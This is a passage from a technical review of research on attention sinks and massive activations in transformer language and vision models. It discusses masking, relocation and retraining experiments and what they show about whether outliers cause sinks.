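Masking the 10% of coordinates with the largest activations is as harmful as masking all coordinates, while masking the 70% with the largest gains is nearly harmless. If that 70% had included all the largest activations, masking it should have done at least as much damage as masking the 10%. Some outlier coordinates must therefore be among the 30% with the smallest gains. This would also explain why random masks do damage, since they can hit an outlier coordinate in some layers.

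On this interpretation, heads can probably still read the first token's most important outliers after masking by gain. Attention to that token falls anyway, so other coordinates in its vector must also add to its score. This agrees with the sink that remains in GPT-2. The evidence is weaker, though, because Shi and colleagues show the change in attention maps and give no sink rate.

They also argue that weakening the sink is better than removing it. In the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking 10% of coordinates raised mean accuracy on five tasks from 64.4% to 64.9%, while masking all of them lowered it to 37.9%. The gain is small, and in a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the mask without further training slightly lowered the score on all five tasks.

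The fall to 37.9% is also weak evidence that eliminating sinks is harmful, because masking everything may not eliminate the sink. If the attention block has no key or value biases, a fully masked token has a key and a value of zero. It can still receive most of the weight if the other scores are negative, but it adds nothing to the head's output. The model may have failed because it lost the vector that the sink token normally supplies. The same could have happened when Sun and colleagues zeroed the massive activations in LLaMA2.

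Fine-tuning recovered most of the lost accuracy. When Shi and colleagues trained the model with the first token fully masked in the attention inputs after the outlier appears, mean accuracy reached 62.2%, about two points below ordinary fine-tuning. So a model can learn to perform fairly well when those attention blocks read nothing from the outlier. This result doesn't show whether the model still sends its spare attention to the first token, but an attention map from the same run could.

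For comparison, they fine-tuned the model with gates added to its attention blocks, a method that does target sinks. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 49.5%, compared with 53.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. But they note that adding gates to a trained model may disrupt what it has already learned, so the lower score doesn't isolate the effect of losing the sink.

### Removing directions instead of coordinates

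A sink signal can lie in a subspace that doesn't line up with individual coordinates. Nicola Cancedda's *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) filters out whole subspaces of the residual stream. Cancedda defines them by decomposing the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors back to word predictions, then sorting the resulting directions by their strength in those matrices. The weakest directions hardly affect the predicted word, so Cancedda calls the signals there "dark".

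Those dark directions carried the signal for attention sinks. Cancedda could suppress large parts of the remaining spectrum and keep the model's loss low, as long as the sinks survived. The sink signal therefore lies in a part of the stream that has little to do with word meaning, as expected of an outlier that is the same in every text. But a subspace can contain both the massive activations and many smaller signals about the first token. Filtering it removes both, so the experiment can't show whether the heads need the extreme values.

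Researchers can also make the edit one step later, on the key. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studies models that read images and text together, in which some image tokens become sinks. The keys of these sink tokens share a single recognisable direction. At each layer, the researchers find the image tokens whose keys point closely enough along that direction and remove it from those keys.

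In four models with visual sinks, this cut the largest share of in-image attention on any one token about tenfold. The most-attended image token was never inside the task-relevant region before the edit, but afterwards it was inside on 16 to 72% of images, depending on the model. In InternVL3, which has no visual sinks, the criterion selected fewer than one token per image and the edit had almost no effect, which suggests that it doesn't disturb attention in general. In Gemma-4, however, removing the signature changed the model's output without clearing the sinks from the attention map.

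The near-complete effect in most of these models contrasts with the 65% that remained in GPT-2, but the two edits intervene at different steps. Removing a direction from the key deletes the signal regardless of which coordinates it came from. The result is strong evidence that heads identify visual sinks by that direction, but provides very little evidence about whether a massive activation produced it. Deleting three specific coordinates in GPT-2 tests the outlier's contribution directly, but other coordinates can still supply the same direction.

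### Does the outlier work through the value vector?

All these experiments assume that the outlier helps the sink by shaping its key. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) disputes that massive activations are the main cause of concentrated attention. It proposes that sinks and outliers both limit mixing, the tendency of repeated attention to average the tokens' vectors together. In this account, the sink reduces mixing among the ordinary tokens by drawing attention to itself, while the outlier reduces mixing between the sink token and the rest.

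Normalisation may explain how an outlier could do that, because it shrinks the sink token's other coordinates to almost nothing. If the value matrix gives the outlier coordinates little weight, the token's value is small, and other tokens can attend to it heavily without taking much information from it. If the outlier is removed, the token's ordinary content returns to its value, and every head with a sink would then add that content to all later tokens.

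The paper's most important experimental claim is that removing the sink token's value vector can recover the sink even when massive activations are entirely suppressed. Values don't affect the attention weights of their own layer, so with the model's weights fixed, the effect must come through later layers. Plausibly, the value vector changes the other tokens' representations so that their later queries no longer match the sink token's key, and removing it prevents this change.

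If the recovery is close to complete and needs no retraining, it changes how the earlier ablations should be interpreted. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the sinks in LLaMA3 8B by dropping an early MLP's output at the first token. The heads might have lost the ability to recognise the token, which is the natural reading, or they might have recognised it until its value disturbed the queries. Repeating that ablation while also zeroing the first token's values would separate the two explanations. If the sink returned, it would mean that the trained model can identify the token without its outlier, and that the outlier is necessary only when the token's value is present to disturb the queries.

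*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) also connects outliers to the value path, but through training. Because many tokens attend to the sink, their gradients accumulate there, and the paper argues that massive activations develop to dampen this accumulation. If so, the sink causes the outlier, which reverses the usual causal order.

Removing the sink's value vector has side effects. *Contribution Weights* (2026) describes setting the first token's value to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the outlier left in place. Normally, in heads with small outputs, the output points away from the typical direction of the other tokens' values or at right angles to it. With the sink's value gone, these outputs turned towards that direction. The sink's value, even where it is small, therefore cancels weak contributions from other tokens. Deleting it changes what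 later layers receive, so the value deletion also needs to be run with the outlier intact, to show how much the deletion alone alters the sink.

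## Does moving the outlier to another token move the sink?

Moving an outlier to a token that normally has none tests whether the outlier is sufficient to attract attention. Deleting it can't show this, because the heads may fail for another reason once the deletion has disrupted the model. Moving the outlier should also disrupt the model less than deleting it, since the moved outlier could still supply the constant vector that heads normally get from the sink token.

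### How much a deletion disrupts

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, held the three largest outlier coordinates in Llama-3-8B at zero or at their median after every layer, for all tokens. Average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, and no other token replaced it as the sink. The average entropy of a row of attention weights rose from 1.37 to 3.84 nats, so the freed attention spread out.

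Li calls the effect "surgical" because tokens' average attention to themselves and to the previous token barely changed. But the edit seems to have done more than remove the sink. The clamped model's average attention to the first token and average entropy are close to the values of about 0.042 and 3.88 nats that would result if every head spread its attention evenly over the 128-token texts. If the heads had lost only their sinks, the softmax would have redistributed the freed weight to the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights, and attention to the current and previous tokens should have roughly tripled. The loss rose from 3.2 to 14.1, which is worse than the 11.8 that a model would get by guessing uniformly among Llama 3's 128,256 vocabulary items.

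The same edit left the sinks of two smaller models intact. Attention to the first token went from 0.547 to 0.550 in GPT-2 and from 0.640 to 0.713 in Pythia 410M, although the loss more than doubled in both. In GPT-2, Li clamped coordinates 138, 378 and 447. Ran-Milo and colleagues had removed the same three from the keys, which reduced the attention by a third. Clamping the values themselves did not reduce it, which supports the earlier suggestion that heads also identify the first token by its smaller coordinates. The Pythia result agrees with the earlier finding that its sinks survive the removal of three MLP outputs, and this time the outliers cannot have grown back in the clamped coordinates.

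So these two trained models apparently don't need their largest outliers for their attention sinks. But Li tested only eight sequences and three coordinates per model, and a smaller outlier in another coordinate could have remained.

### Moving outliers in image models

The most thorough relocation experiments use vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information about the whole image. These models have no causal mask, so no patch stands out by being first. Some patches, mostly in uniform background, still develop very long vectors and draw much of the CLS token's attention. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of vision transformer with additional blank tokens, called registers, and the long vectors disappeared from the image patches.

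In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) achieved much the same without retraining. They found that the long vectors in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 appear after the MLP of layer 6 and that high attention from CLS follows. They averaged each earlier MLP unit's activation over the outlier patches of many images and kept the ten units with the highest averages, calling these units register neurons. In DINOv2 ViT-L/14, they kept 45.

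To move the outliers, they edited these units during the forward pass. They found each unit's highest activation on any token, wrote that value at the chosen token, and set the unit to zero at all other tokens. When they chose a random patch, its vector became long and it received high last-layer attention from CLS, while both measures stayed low for all other patches. The result was the same in both models.

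The same edit on randomly chosen units failed, even when the researchers gave those units the activation values of the register neurons. The chosen patch's vector stayed short, so this control shows that only certain units can produce an outlier. It doesn't show how heads would respond to a vector as long as the outlier but pointing in another direction. The swap of position signals in GPT-2 came closer to testing that.

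The edit also changes more than the outlier coordinates, because each register neuron writes to every coordinate, though most strongly to a few, such as 408 and 579 in OpenCLIP. In that model, the edit stops at layer 5, and the units in layer 6 then respond to it without being edited themselves. Jiang and colleagues therefore move the trigger for the outlier, along with whatever else the register neurons write.

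Moving the outlier leaves the rest of the original patch's vector behind. This is clearest when the destination is a "test-time register", an extra token added to the input. Its vector starts as all zeros, yet the token takes over the outliers and the attention from CLS. Starting from random numbers or the average patch instead made little difference to the attention maps, and accuracy when classifying images from the register alone was 84.5 to 84.6% in all three cases. The outlier therefore attracts attention without the content of the patch where it normally occurs.

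### Moving costs almost nothing

In DINOv2, the test-time register preserved or improved performance on every task below. Mean IoU measures the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Task | Unedited | Test-time register | Retrained with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification, accuracy | 86.3% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| ADE20k segmentation, mean IoU | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| NYUv2 depth estimation, error (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.378 | 0.382 |
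| Segmentation from CLS attention, mean IoU | 38.3 | 38.9 | 33.9 |
| Finding objects without labels, VOC 2007 | 32.2% | 53.8% | 56.2% |

The large gain in finding objects makes sense because the method compares patches with one another, and outlier patches distort the comparison. OpenCLIP's score for finding objects barely changed (30.8 to 30.9%), but segmentation from its attention maps improved from 34.7 to 40.0.

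The OpenCLIP results also directly compare moving the outlier with deleting it. The unedited model had 71.3% accuracy on ImageNet without task-specific training. Setting the register neurons to zero on all tokens lowered accuracy to 55.6%, but setting them to zero on the image patches and activating them on the added token kept it at 71.3%. The patches lose the same neuron activations in both edits, so the drop must come from removing the outlier altogether, not from removing it from the patches.

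In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues removed the outlier from the added token too. They recorded the average key $\mathbf{k}'$ and value $\mathbf{v}'$ that the test-time register produced in each head over 1,000 images, then inserted these fixed vectors directly into the attention computation:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[\,K^\top \;\; \mathbf{k}'\,]}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ \mathbf{v}'^\top \end{bmatrix}.$$

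With the register neurons set to zero, no layer contained any long vectors, and accuracy was again 71.3%. The attention maps were about as clean as with the register. Evidently, this trained model can work without outliers if something else supplies the key and value they normally produce. Jiang and colleagues did not try this on language models, whose outliers are far larger relative to ordinary activations.

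The relocated outlier also erases most of what its new token contained, and later layers seem to use hardly anything in that token except the outlier. OpenAI's CLIP can mistake an object for whatever is written on a label attached to it, and it made this mistake on 50.5% of about 1,000 test images with such labels. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches containing the text, this fell to 7.5%, practically the same as when they painted over the text (7.6%).

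### Repeated words as extra first tokens

A language model can develop a second outlier without being edited. Some models told to repeat a word many times eventually drift into unrelated text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this to repeated tokens acquiring the same kind of long vector as the first token. This took about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

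The first token's attention output is simply its own transformed value. A late copy in a long run of identical tokens attends almost entirely to tokens with the same value, and the average of identical values is that value again. The words before the run are the only difference. Suppose there are $k$ of them, each scoring $\delta$ higher than a repeated token. Their share of the attention after $n$ repetitions is

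$$\frac{k e^{\delta}}{k e^{\delta} + n}.$$

If four earlier words each have an attention score 3 higher than that of each repeated token, they receive 62% of the attention after 50 repetitions and 7% after 1,000. Yona and colleagues prove more generally that, as repetitions increase, the last repeated token's representation converges to the one it would have if it stood alone. In LLaMA2, first-layer heads mostly give higher scores to tokens other than the current one, which would favor the earlier words and may help explain why so many repetitions are necessary.

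In LLaMA2-7B's middle layers, repeated copies of "the" received about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence. A sink rate with a threshold of 0.3 might still not count them as sinks, because attention spreads across the copies. Gu and colleagues found this spread in texts of a single repeated token.

This is good evidence that a later token can become a sink, but it doesn't isolate the outlier's effect. The proof applies to the token's whole representation, so a repeated token also acquires everything else that distinguishes a first token. To separate the outlier's effect from the rest, an experimenter would have to stop the outlier from forming and check whether the repeated tokens still attract attention.

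Yona and colleagues identified one or two MLP units per model that write the long vectors, which they call sink neurons. In LLaMA2-7B these are units 7890 and 10411 of the second layer, where earlier work also located the source of the massive activations. Setting such a unit to zero greatly shortened the vectors of both the first token and the repeated tokens. Their plots for this ablation show vector lengths but not attention, so the experiment confirms that these units write the outlier but doesn't show that the extra sinks disappeared.

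Repeating a token does not always produce a sink. In LLaMA2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not, and Yona and colleagues suggest that other factors are involved.

They also designed a milder edit that leaves the first token alone. It copies the sink neuron's activation on the second token to every later token, which prevents new outliers from forming. In their examples, the models no longer strayed from the task when repeating a word. Across five standard benchmarks and three models, score changes ranged from −1.83 to +0.97 points, whereas zeroing all massive activations reduces LLaMA2-7B to guessing. The copying edit should also weaken the outlier that LLaMA2-7B normally puts on the first period or newline, so the model may need an outlier on only one token.

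### Making a later token look like the first

Researchers can also intervene before any MLP writes the outlier, most simply by changing the first token, as in the vocabulary test on Llama 2 7B. Sun and colleagues (2026) ran that test on seven Llama and Qwen models in all, and between 98.40% and 99.93% of vocabulary items developed massive activations. Most exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values.

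The vocabulary test measures outliers but not attention. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) partly fill this gap by removing the beginning-of-sequence marker, so that an ordinary word comes first. From the third layer of Llama-3.1-8B onwards, the first-token sink rate was 95.39% with the marker and 95.35% without it. Both the outlier and the sink therefore depend on a token being first, regardless of which word it is.

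An experimenter can give a later token the same advantage by preventing it from attending to anything before it. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang, Sun and Hu, 2026) describes this experiment in Llama-2, where the token at index 10 immediately became a new sink. A preliminary, unreviewed note from 2026 reports that in Qwen3-8B, blocking a later token's attention to earlier tokens in only the first two layers was enough to make it attract about as much attention as the first token. The MLP that writes the massive activations in that model is in layer 7, so the token's representation must still carry some effect of the blocking when it reaches that layer.

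Peng and colleagues offer an explanation based on averaging. Suppose that all value vectors have length 1 and share a component of size $\alpha$ along a common direction, but are otherwise random. The expected squared length of the attention output $\mathbf{c}$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{c}\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the weight on token $i$. A token that sees only itself has $\sum_i p_i^2 = 1$, the largest possible value. Spreading attention over more tokens lowers the sum because the random parts partly cancel. In Llama-3.1-8B, the length of the first layer's attention output falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at index 64.

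However, length alone seems too weak a cue. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average output lengths at the first and second tokens are 1.04 and 1.03, yet only the first token normally becomes a sink. The direction of the output probably matters too. Peng and colleagues find that it is more consistent at the first token, because other tokens mix in different words each time.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* also tests this signal without changing which tokens the token can attend to. Amplifying the variance of a token's attention output (the spread of its coordinates around their mean) consistently turned that token into a dominant sink. According to Peng and colleagues, the same work found that lengthening the token's vector did not have this effect. RMSNorm cancels any uniform rescaling, so this result isn't evidence against massive activations as a cause of sinks.

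Preventing a token from attending to other tokens and amplifying its attention output both change an earlier step that could cause the outlier and the sink separately. A more decisive experiment would prevent token 10 from attending to other tokens and also clip any massive activation that forms there. If token 10 still became a sink, heads would have to be attending to it because of something other than the size of the outlier.

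### When the marker or the training data changes

By contrast, Peng and colleagues report that removing the beginning-of-sequence marker in Mistral-7B cut the sink rate at the first position from 87.45% to 1.87%. They conclude that the marker alone drives the sink there, and they attribute this to Mistral's sliding window, which prevents later tokens from attending to the start of a long text.

But the sink may have moved instead of disappearing. Oh and colleagues found that, without the marker, Mistral-7B's massive activations were on the first period, where a measurement at the first position would miss them. The loss also fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, whereas zeroing the massive activations in Mistral-7B makes the model collapse completely. This is more consistent with the sink moving than disappearing, though the versions of the model may differ and Peng and colleagues did not report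 attention to the period.

Training can also change where a sink forms. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) inserted the same fixed token at a chosen position in every pre-training text. When the token was near the start, for instance at position 2, it took attention away from the first token. When it was placed beyond about position 16, the first token became the sink again. One likely reason is that the causal mask stops earlier tokens from attending to the fixed one, so the later it appears, the more tokens would have to put their spare attention elsewhere.

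## Can a model be trained to have sinks without outliers, or outliers without sinks?

Retraining a model, unlike editing a finished one, lets heads learn to form sinks without outliers. If they do, transformers in general don't need outliers for sinks. A model with large outliers but few sinks would show that outliers aren't enough to produce sinks. Sun and colleagues (2026) report both results, but their evidence is much stronger for sinks without large outliers than for outliers without sinks.

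### Training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, changing one part of the setup at a time. The models have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, like LLaMA2-7B. The sink ratio in the table is their version of the sink rate and counts sinks on any token in the first half of the text.

| Change to the recipe | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
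|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich normalisation, query-key variant | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| Conditional gate on each attention channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |

Perplexity hardly differs between these models, so poor training doesn't explain why some of them lack sinks or large outliers.

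The paper reports one result for each configuration, without error bars, and mentions no repeat runs with different seeds. Its tests of ordinary training settings give a rough idea of how much results might vary. Across several learning rates, weight decay values, optimiser settings and training budgets, the sink ratio ranged from 18.6% to 63.3% and the largest activation from 1,447 to 12,275. All three models with altered normalisation have outliers far below that range, so the reduction is probably not due to chance. Their sink ratios, however, fall within the range. The results therefore show that sinks survive these changes, but not that DynamicTanh strengthens them.

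The paper also contradicts itself about the amount of training. It reports 100 billion tokens, but its appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which is 10 billion. This shouldn't affect comparisons between models trained with the same recipe, but it matters for predicting the effect of longer training.

The size of the outliers and the number of sinks vary separately even when the model's design stays the same. Training without weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, raised the largest activation to 12,275 and lowered the sink ratio to 33.8%. Doubling the training budget cut the largest activation to 1,848 but raised the sink ratio to 63.3%. Sun and colleagues explain that once an outlier dominates a token's normalised vector, a larger outlier changes that vector very little.

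### Sinks without large outliers

Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm, which limits the size of each block's output before it joins the residual stream:

$$\mathbf{H}_{i+1} = \mathbf{H}_i + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\left(\mathcal{F}_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{H}_i))\right).$$

With 4,096 coordinates, a block's output for each token now has length 64 before the learned gains are applied. If all the gains were 1, no block could add more than 64 to any coordinate, so at least nine blocks would have to contribute to an outlier of 520. In LLaMA2-7B, by comparison, a single MLP block adds more than 2,500.

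However, 520 is well above the cutoff of 100 for a massive activation and may be large enough to produce sinks in the usual way. The sandwich model still applies RMSNorm to the input of every block. If one coordinate is 520 and all the others have a magnitude of 0.2, as in the LLaMA2-7B example, normalisation scales the outlier to almost exactly 64 and shrinks the others to nearly zero. The other coordinates would have to grow to about 8 before they made up half of the vector's squared length. Sun and colleagues report only the largest value, so this model's sinks could still depend on an outlier.

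The query-key variant is stronger evidence because its largest activation, 92, is below the cutoff. This design normalises only the queries and keys on the input side, and Sun and colleagues conclude that outliers mainly serve to influence queries and keys. But the value vectors are then computed from the unnormalised residual stream, where an outlier could dominate them, and training may keep outliers small for that reason instead. The variant takes its query-key normalisation from the OLMo models, so its small activations fit the earlier finding by Owen and colleagues that OLMo-2-7B has no massive activations.

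DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that treats every coordinate separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(\mathbf{x}) = \boldsymbol{\gamma} \odot \tanh(\alpha \mathbf{x}) + \boldsymbol{\beta},$$

where $\alpha$, $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ are learned. The tanh function never leaves the range from −1 to 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, inputs of 10 and 1,000 both give a value within 0.0001 of 1. A huge activation therefore affects the next block no more than a moderately large one, and it can't shrink the token's other coordinates. This rules out the mechanism by which an outlier makes the first token's vector nearly constant in LLaMA2-7B.

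Yet 61.0% of the heads in the DynamicTanh model have sinks. The largest activation is still 153, but unless $\alpha$ is very small, its size gives it no special influence. This is the clearest case of sinks without the usual outlier mechanism. Sun and colleagues write that the model still uses the first token as a stable reference through "alternative strategies", which they do not identify. Perhaps heads can distinguish the first token by the vector it gets from attending only to itself, without an MLP amplifying it.

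Other changes that shrink outliers are less informative. Sun and colleagues replaced the SwiGLU MLPs with single linear layers in one model and with additional attention blocks in another. The largest activation fell to 688 and 637 respectively, while the sink ratio rose to 58.9% and 73.9%. Sinks and outliers can therefore both form without SwiGLU. But these models kept the pre-norm design, so values of this size may still dominate the normalised vector, as in the sandwich model.

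A post-norm experiment by Gu and colleagues shows that the location where outliers are measured also matters. They trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. Switching from pre-norm to post-norm reduced the first-token sink rate only from 18.18% to 13.54%. The massive activations disappeared from the hidden states that pass between layers, but were still present just before the final normalisation in each layer. The next attention block takes the output of that normalisation directly as its input, so it probably receives a vector with a few dominant entries, as in a pre-norm model. The sinks in the post-norm model could therefore still depend on outliers.

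### Changing only the gradients

The models with altered normalisation compute their outputs differently from standard transformers, so they might form sinks in a way that standard transformers can't. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* avoids this problem in one experiment by changing only the gradients, which training uses to adjust the model.

Gradients pass backwards through the same attention weights that carry information forwards. In one head, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ for the value vector of token $s$ is

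$$\nabla_{\mathbf{v}_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} A_{t,s}\,\mathbf{g}_t ,$$

where $A_{t,s}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$, and $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$. If 2,000 later tokens each give the first token half of their attention, and their gradients are identical, the first token's value receives 1,000 times the gradient of a single token. Real gradients agree only partly. In six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the gradient at the first token's attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

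This gradient passes back through RMSNorm, which divides it by roughly the size of the token's vector. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the root-mean-square size is 46.4 for the first token and 0.2 for an ordinary one, so RMSNorm shrinks the first token's gradient about 230 times more. According to the paper, massive activations develop because they shrink the gradient in this way.

If so, weakening the gradient by other means should shrink massive activations without removing the sinks. The researchers tested this with V-scale, which reduces the gradients on the value path, and with a control that changes only the backward pass. In both cases the model kept its sinks, while its massive activations were much smaller than in a matched baseline.

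The backward-only control has the same forward pass as an ordinary pre-norm transformer, so its result implies that a standard transformer can form sinks without the usual massive activations if training doesn't favour them. However, the baselines had at most 1 billion parameters. The researchers also describe the activations as suppressed rather than eliminated, so they might still be large enough to dominate the sink token's normalised vector, as in the sandwich model.

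*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) criticises the gradient explanation as one-sided because it gives a reason for massive activations to reach a certain size, but not for them to shrink later in training. For example, the explanation doesn't account for the drop from 3,818 to 1,848 when Sun and colleagues doubled the training budget.

Earlier experiments also suggested that the training method is a source of outliers. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a synthetic task. When they used plain stochastic gradient descent instead of the Adam optimiser, massive activations disappeared but sinks remained. A toy task is weak evidence about large language models, though the result follows the same pattern as the V-scale experiment.

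Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a related argument about language models in *From Attention to Activation*. Adam rescales the update to each parameter separately, so it treats the residual stream's coordinate axes differently from other directions. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, applies Adam's rule in a rotated coordinate system, which should make it harder for outliers to build up in single coordinates. They combined it with a separate remedy for sinks, a change to the softmax.

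### Large outliers with few sinks

Sun and colleagues trained models with large outliers but fewer sinks by changing which predictions count in the loss. Normally, the loss includes the prediction at every position. When they counted only positions 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, while the largest activation grew tenfold to 38,470. Three other models whose loss excluded the early positions had sink ratios between 1.2% and 8.0% and largest activations between 7,193 and 42,365. Changing the maximum length while keeping the early positions in the loss left the sink ratio at 42 to 46%. They conclude that sinks mainly support short-range prediction, because a head that has no use for distant tokens can put the spare attention on the first one.

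But Sun and colleagues calculated the sink ratio on 64-token texts for every model, including those whose training loss excluded the first 1,000 positions. The heads in those models only had to help with predictions after that point. They might form sinks when making those later predictions and still behave differently in the first 64 tokens.

The extreme size of the outliers suggests that these models may have sinks that the 64-token test misses. RMSNorm makes an outlier of 38,470 practically equivalent to one of 3,818 in the forward pass, so the forward mechanism doesn't explain why outliers grow so large. If the gradient explanation is right, very large outliers suggest that many later tokens attend to the outlier token and send gradients back to it, which would make it a sink. Measuring the sink ratio on texts of 4,096 tokens would show whether this is true.

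Another experiment by Sun and colleagues doesn't have this mismatch. They kept the total width of the attention heads fixed but divided it into 512 heads of 8 dimensions per layer instead of 32 heads of 128. The sink ratio was only 11.0%, although the largest activation was still 1,205. They attribute this to small heads having too little room to separate the sink token's key from the others.

This shows that an outlier above 1,000 doesn't make most heads form sinks. However, the model is not an example of outliers without sinks, because 11.0% of its 16,384 heads is about 1,800 sink heads, compared with about 470 in the baseline.

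Some designs strengthen both sinks and outliers. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) examines a version of LLaMA-3.2-1B that uses a second set of normalised weights to mix representations from different layers. Attention became more concentrated on the first token, and the outliers grew. The paper traces both effects to a common architectural cause, so the fact that they increased together doesn't show that either one depends on the other.

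### Giving heads another way to discard attention

If heads form sinks to avoid adding information they don't need, then another way to turn down a head's output should make sinks unnecessary. Gated attention does this by multiplying the head's output $\mathbf{y}$ by numbers between 0 and 1, which it calculates from the current token's normalised vector $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$:

$$\mathbf{y}' = \mathbf{y} \odot \sigma(\mathbf{W}_g \tilde{\mathbf{h}}).$$

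The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With one gate per channel (a single coordinate of a head's output), Sun and colleagues found a sink ratio of 4.5% and a largest activation of 202. With one gate per head, they found a sink ratio of 6.4% and a largest activation of 186. The effect also holds in much longer training. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no attention sink in gated models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

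The gate only has this effect if it responds to the context. Fixed gates for each channel left the sink ratio at 42.2%, and gates that depended only on the token's position left it at 41.1%. This supports the idea that a sink works as a switch for the head. But context-dependent gates remove sinks and outliers together, so these results can't establish which depends on which. A single context-dependent gate per token, shared by all heads, partly separates the two, leaving sinks in 31.2% of heads while the largest activation was only 316.

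Another option is to add a term to the softmax that belongs to no token:

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(s_{i,j})}{\exp(b_i) + \sum_{m \le i}\exp(s_{i,m})},$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The weights on real tokens can then add up to less than 1, and the remainder contributes nothing to the output. Softmax-1, the change that Kaul and colleagues used, sets $b_i$ to 0. Other models learn a value for $b$, known as a sink logit. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) examined a production model of this kind and found that its twelve full-attention layers put 34% of their attention on the extra term.

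Gu and colleagues made $b_i$ depend on the token by scoring its query against a learned key whose value vector is zero. In their 60-million-parameter model, this key bias reduced the first-token sink rate from 18.18% to 0.00%, while 73.34% of heads had a sink on the bias. The model had no massive activations. Sun and colleagues (2024) had already found that adding a learned key and value to each head prevents massive activations.

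These models show that massive activations can disappear when no token has to act as a sink. They aren't examples of token sinks without outliers, because the bias is a parameter rather than a token and its key doesn't come from the residual stream.

Gu and colleagues then made the bias harder to use by giving it a fixed, nonzero value vector, which heads would add to their output whenever they attended to the bias. As they lengthened this vector, attention moved back to the first token. In one series, the share of heads with a sink on the bias fell to 1.51% and the share with a sink on the first token rose to 25.88%. Massive activations also returned. In ordinary pre-norm training, outliers therefore seem to develop when the model has to use a real token as its sink, as the gradient explanation would predict.

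The same researchers also removed the requirement that attention weights add up to 1 by using sigmoid attention, which converts each score into a weight independently of the others. In a 1-billion-parameter model, this reduced the sink rate from 45.11% to 2.46% and prevented massive activations, while the validation loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. In the small model, rescaling the sigmoid weights so that they added up to 1 again produced a sink rate of 30.24%. The sum constraint is therefore a more likely explanation than the exponential function for why sinks are useful.

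Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort had proposed a similar explanation in *Quantizable Transformers* (2023). They argued that some heads learn to leave the residual stream unchanged. An ordinary softmax can't produce weights of exactly zero, so training pushes its inputs to extremes, which creates outliers elsewhere in the network. Their clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly beyond the range 0 to 1 and then clips them to it, so a weight can be exactly zero. They also tried gates on the heads' outputs, and both methods reduced outliers.

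Peng and colleagues instead made sinks easier to form. In every layer, their force-sink masking reserves some coordinates of the stream for the first token and the rest for all other tokens. Heads can then recognise the first token by which coordinates it uses, without needing an extreme value, and the researchers argue that this reduces the pressure to develop outliers. Sinks formed sooner, and the models outperformed the ordinary transformer by about as much as gated attention did, so better performance doesn't require removing sinks.

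Shi and colleagues describe sinks as a consequence of massive activations, not of the softmax. Their evidence comes from already trained models, where the heads may well rely on the outliers. Their claim is hard to extend to transformers in general, because sinks form without the usual massive activations in the DynamicTanh and V-scale results.

### Do outliers help training in other ways?

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that outliers are essential for stable training because they rescale a token's other coordinates through RMSNorm. Suppose an outlier has a magnitude equal to a fraction $r$ of the vector's length, and its learned gain is close to zero. The root-mean-square size of the normalised vector is then at most about

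$$g_{\max}\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

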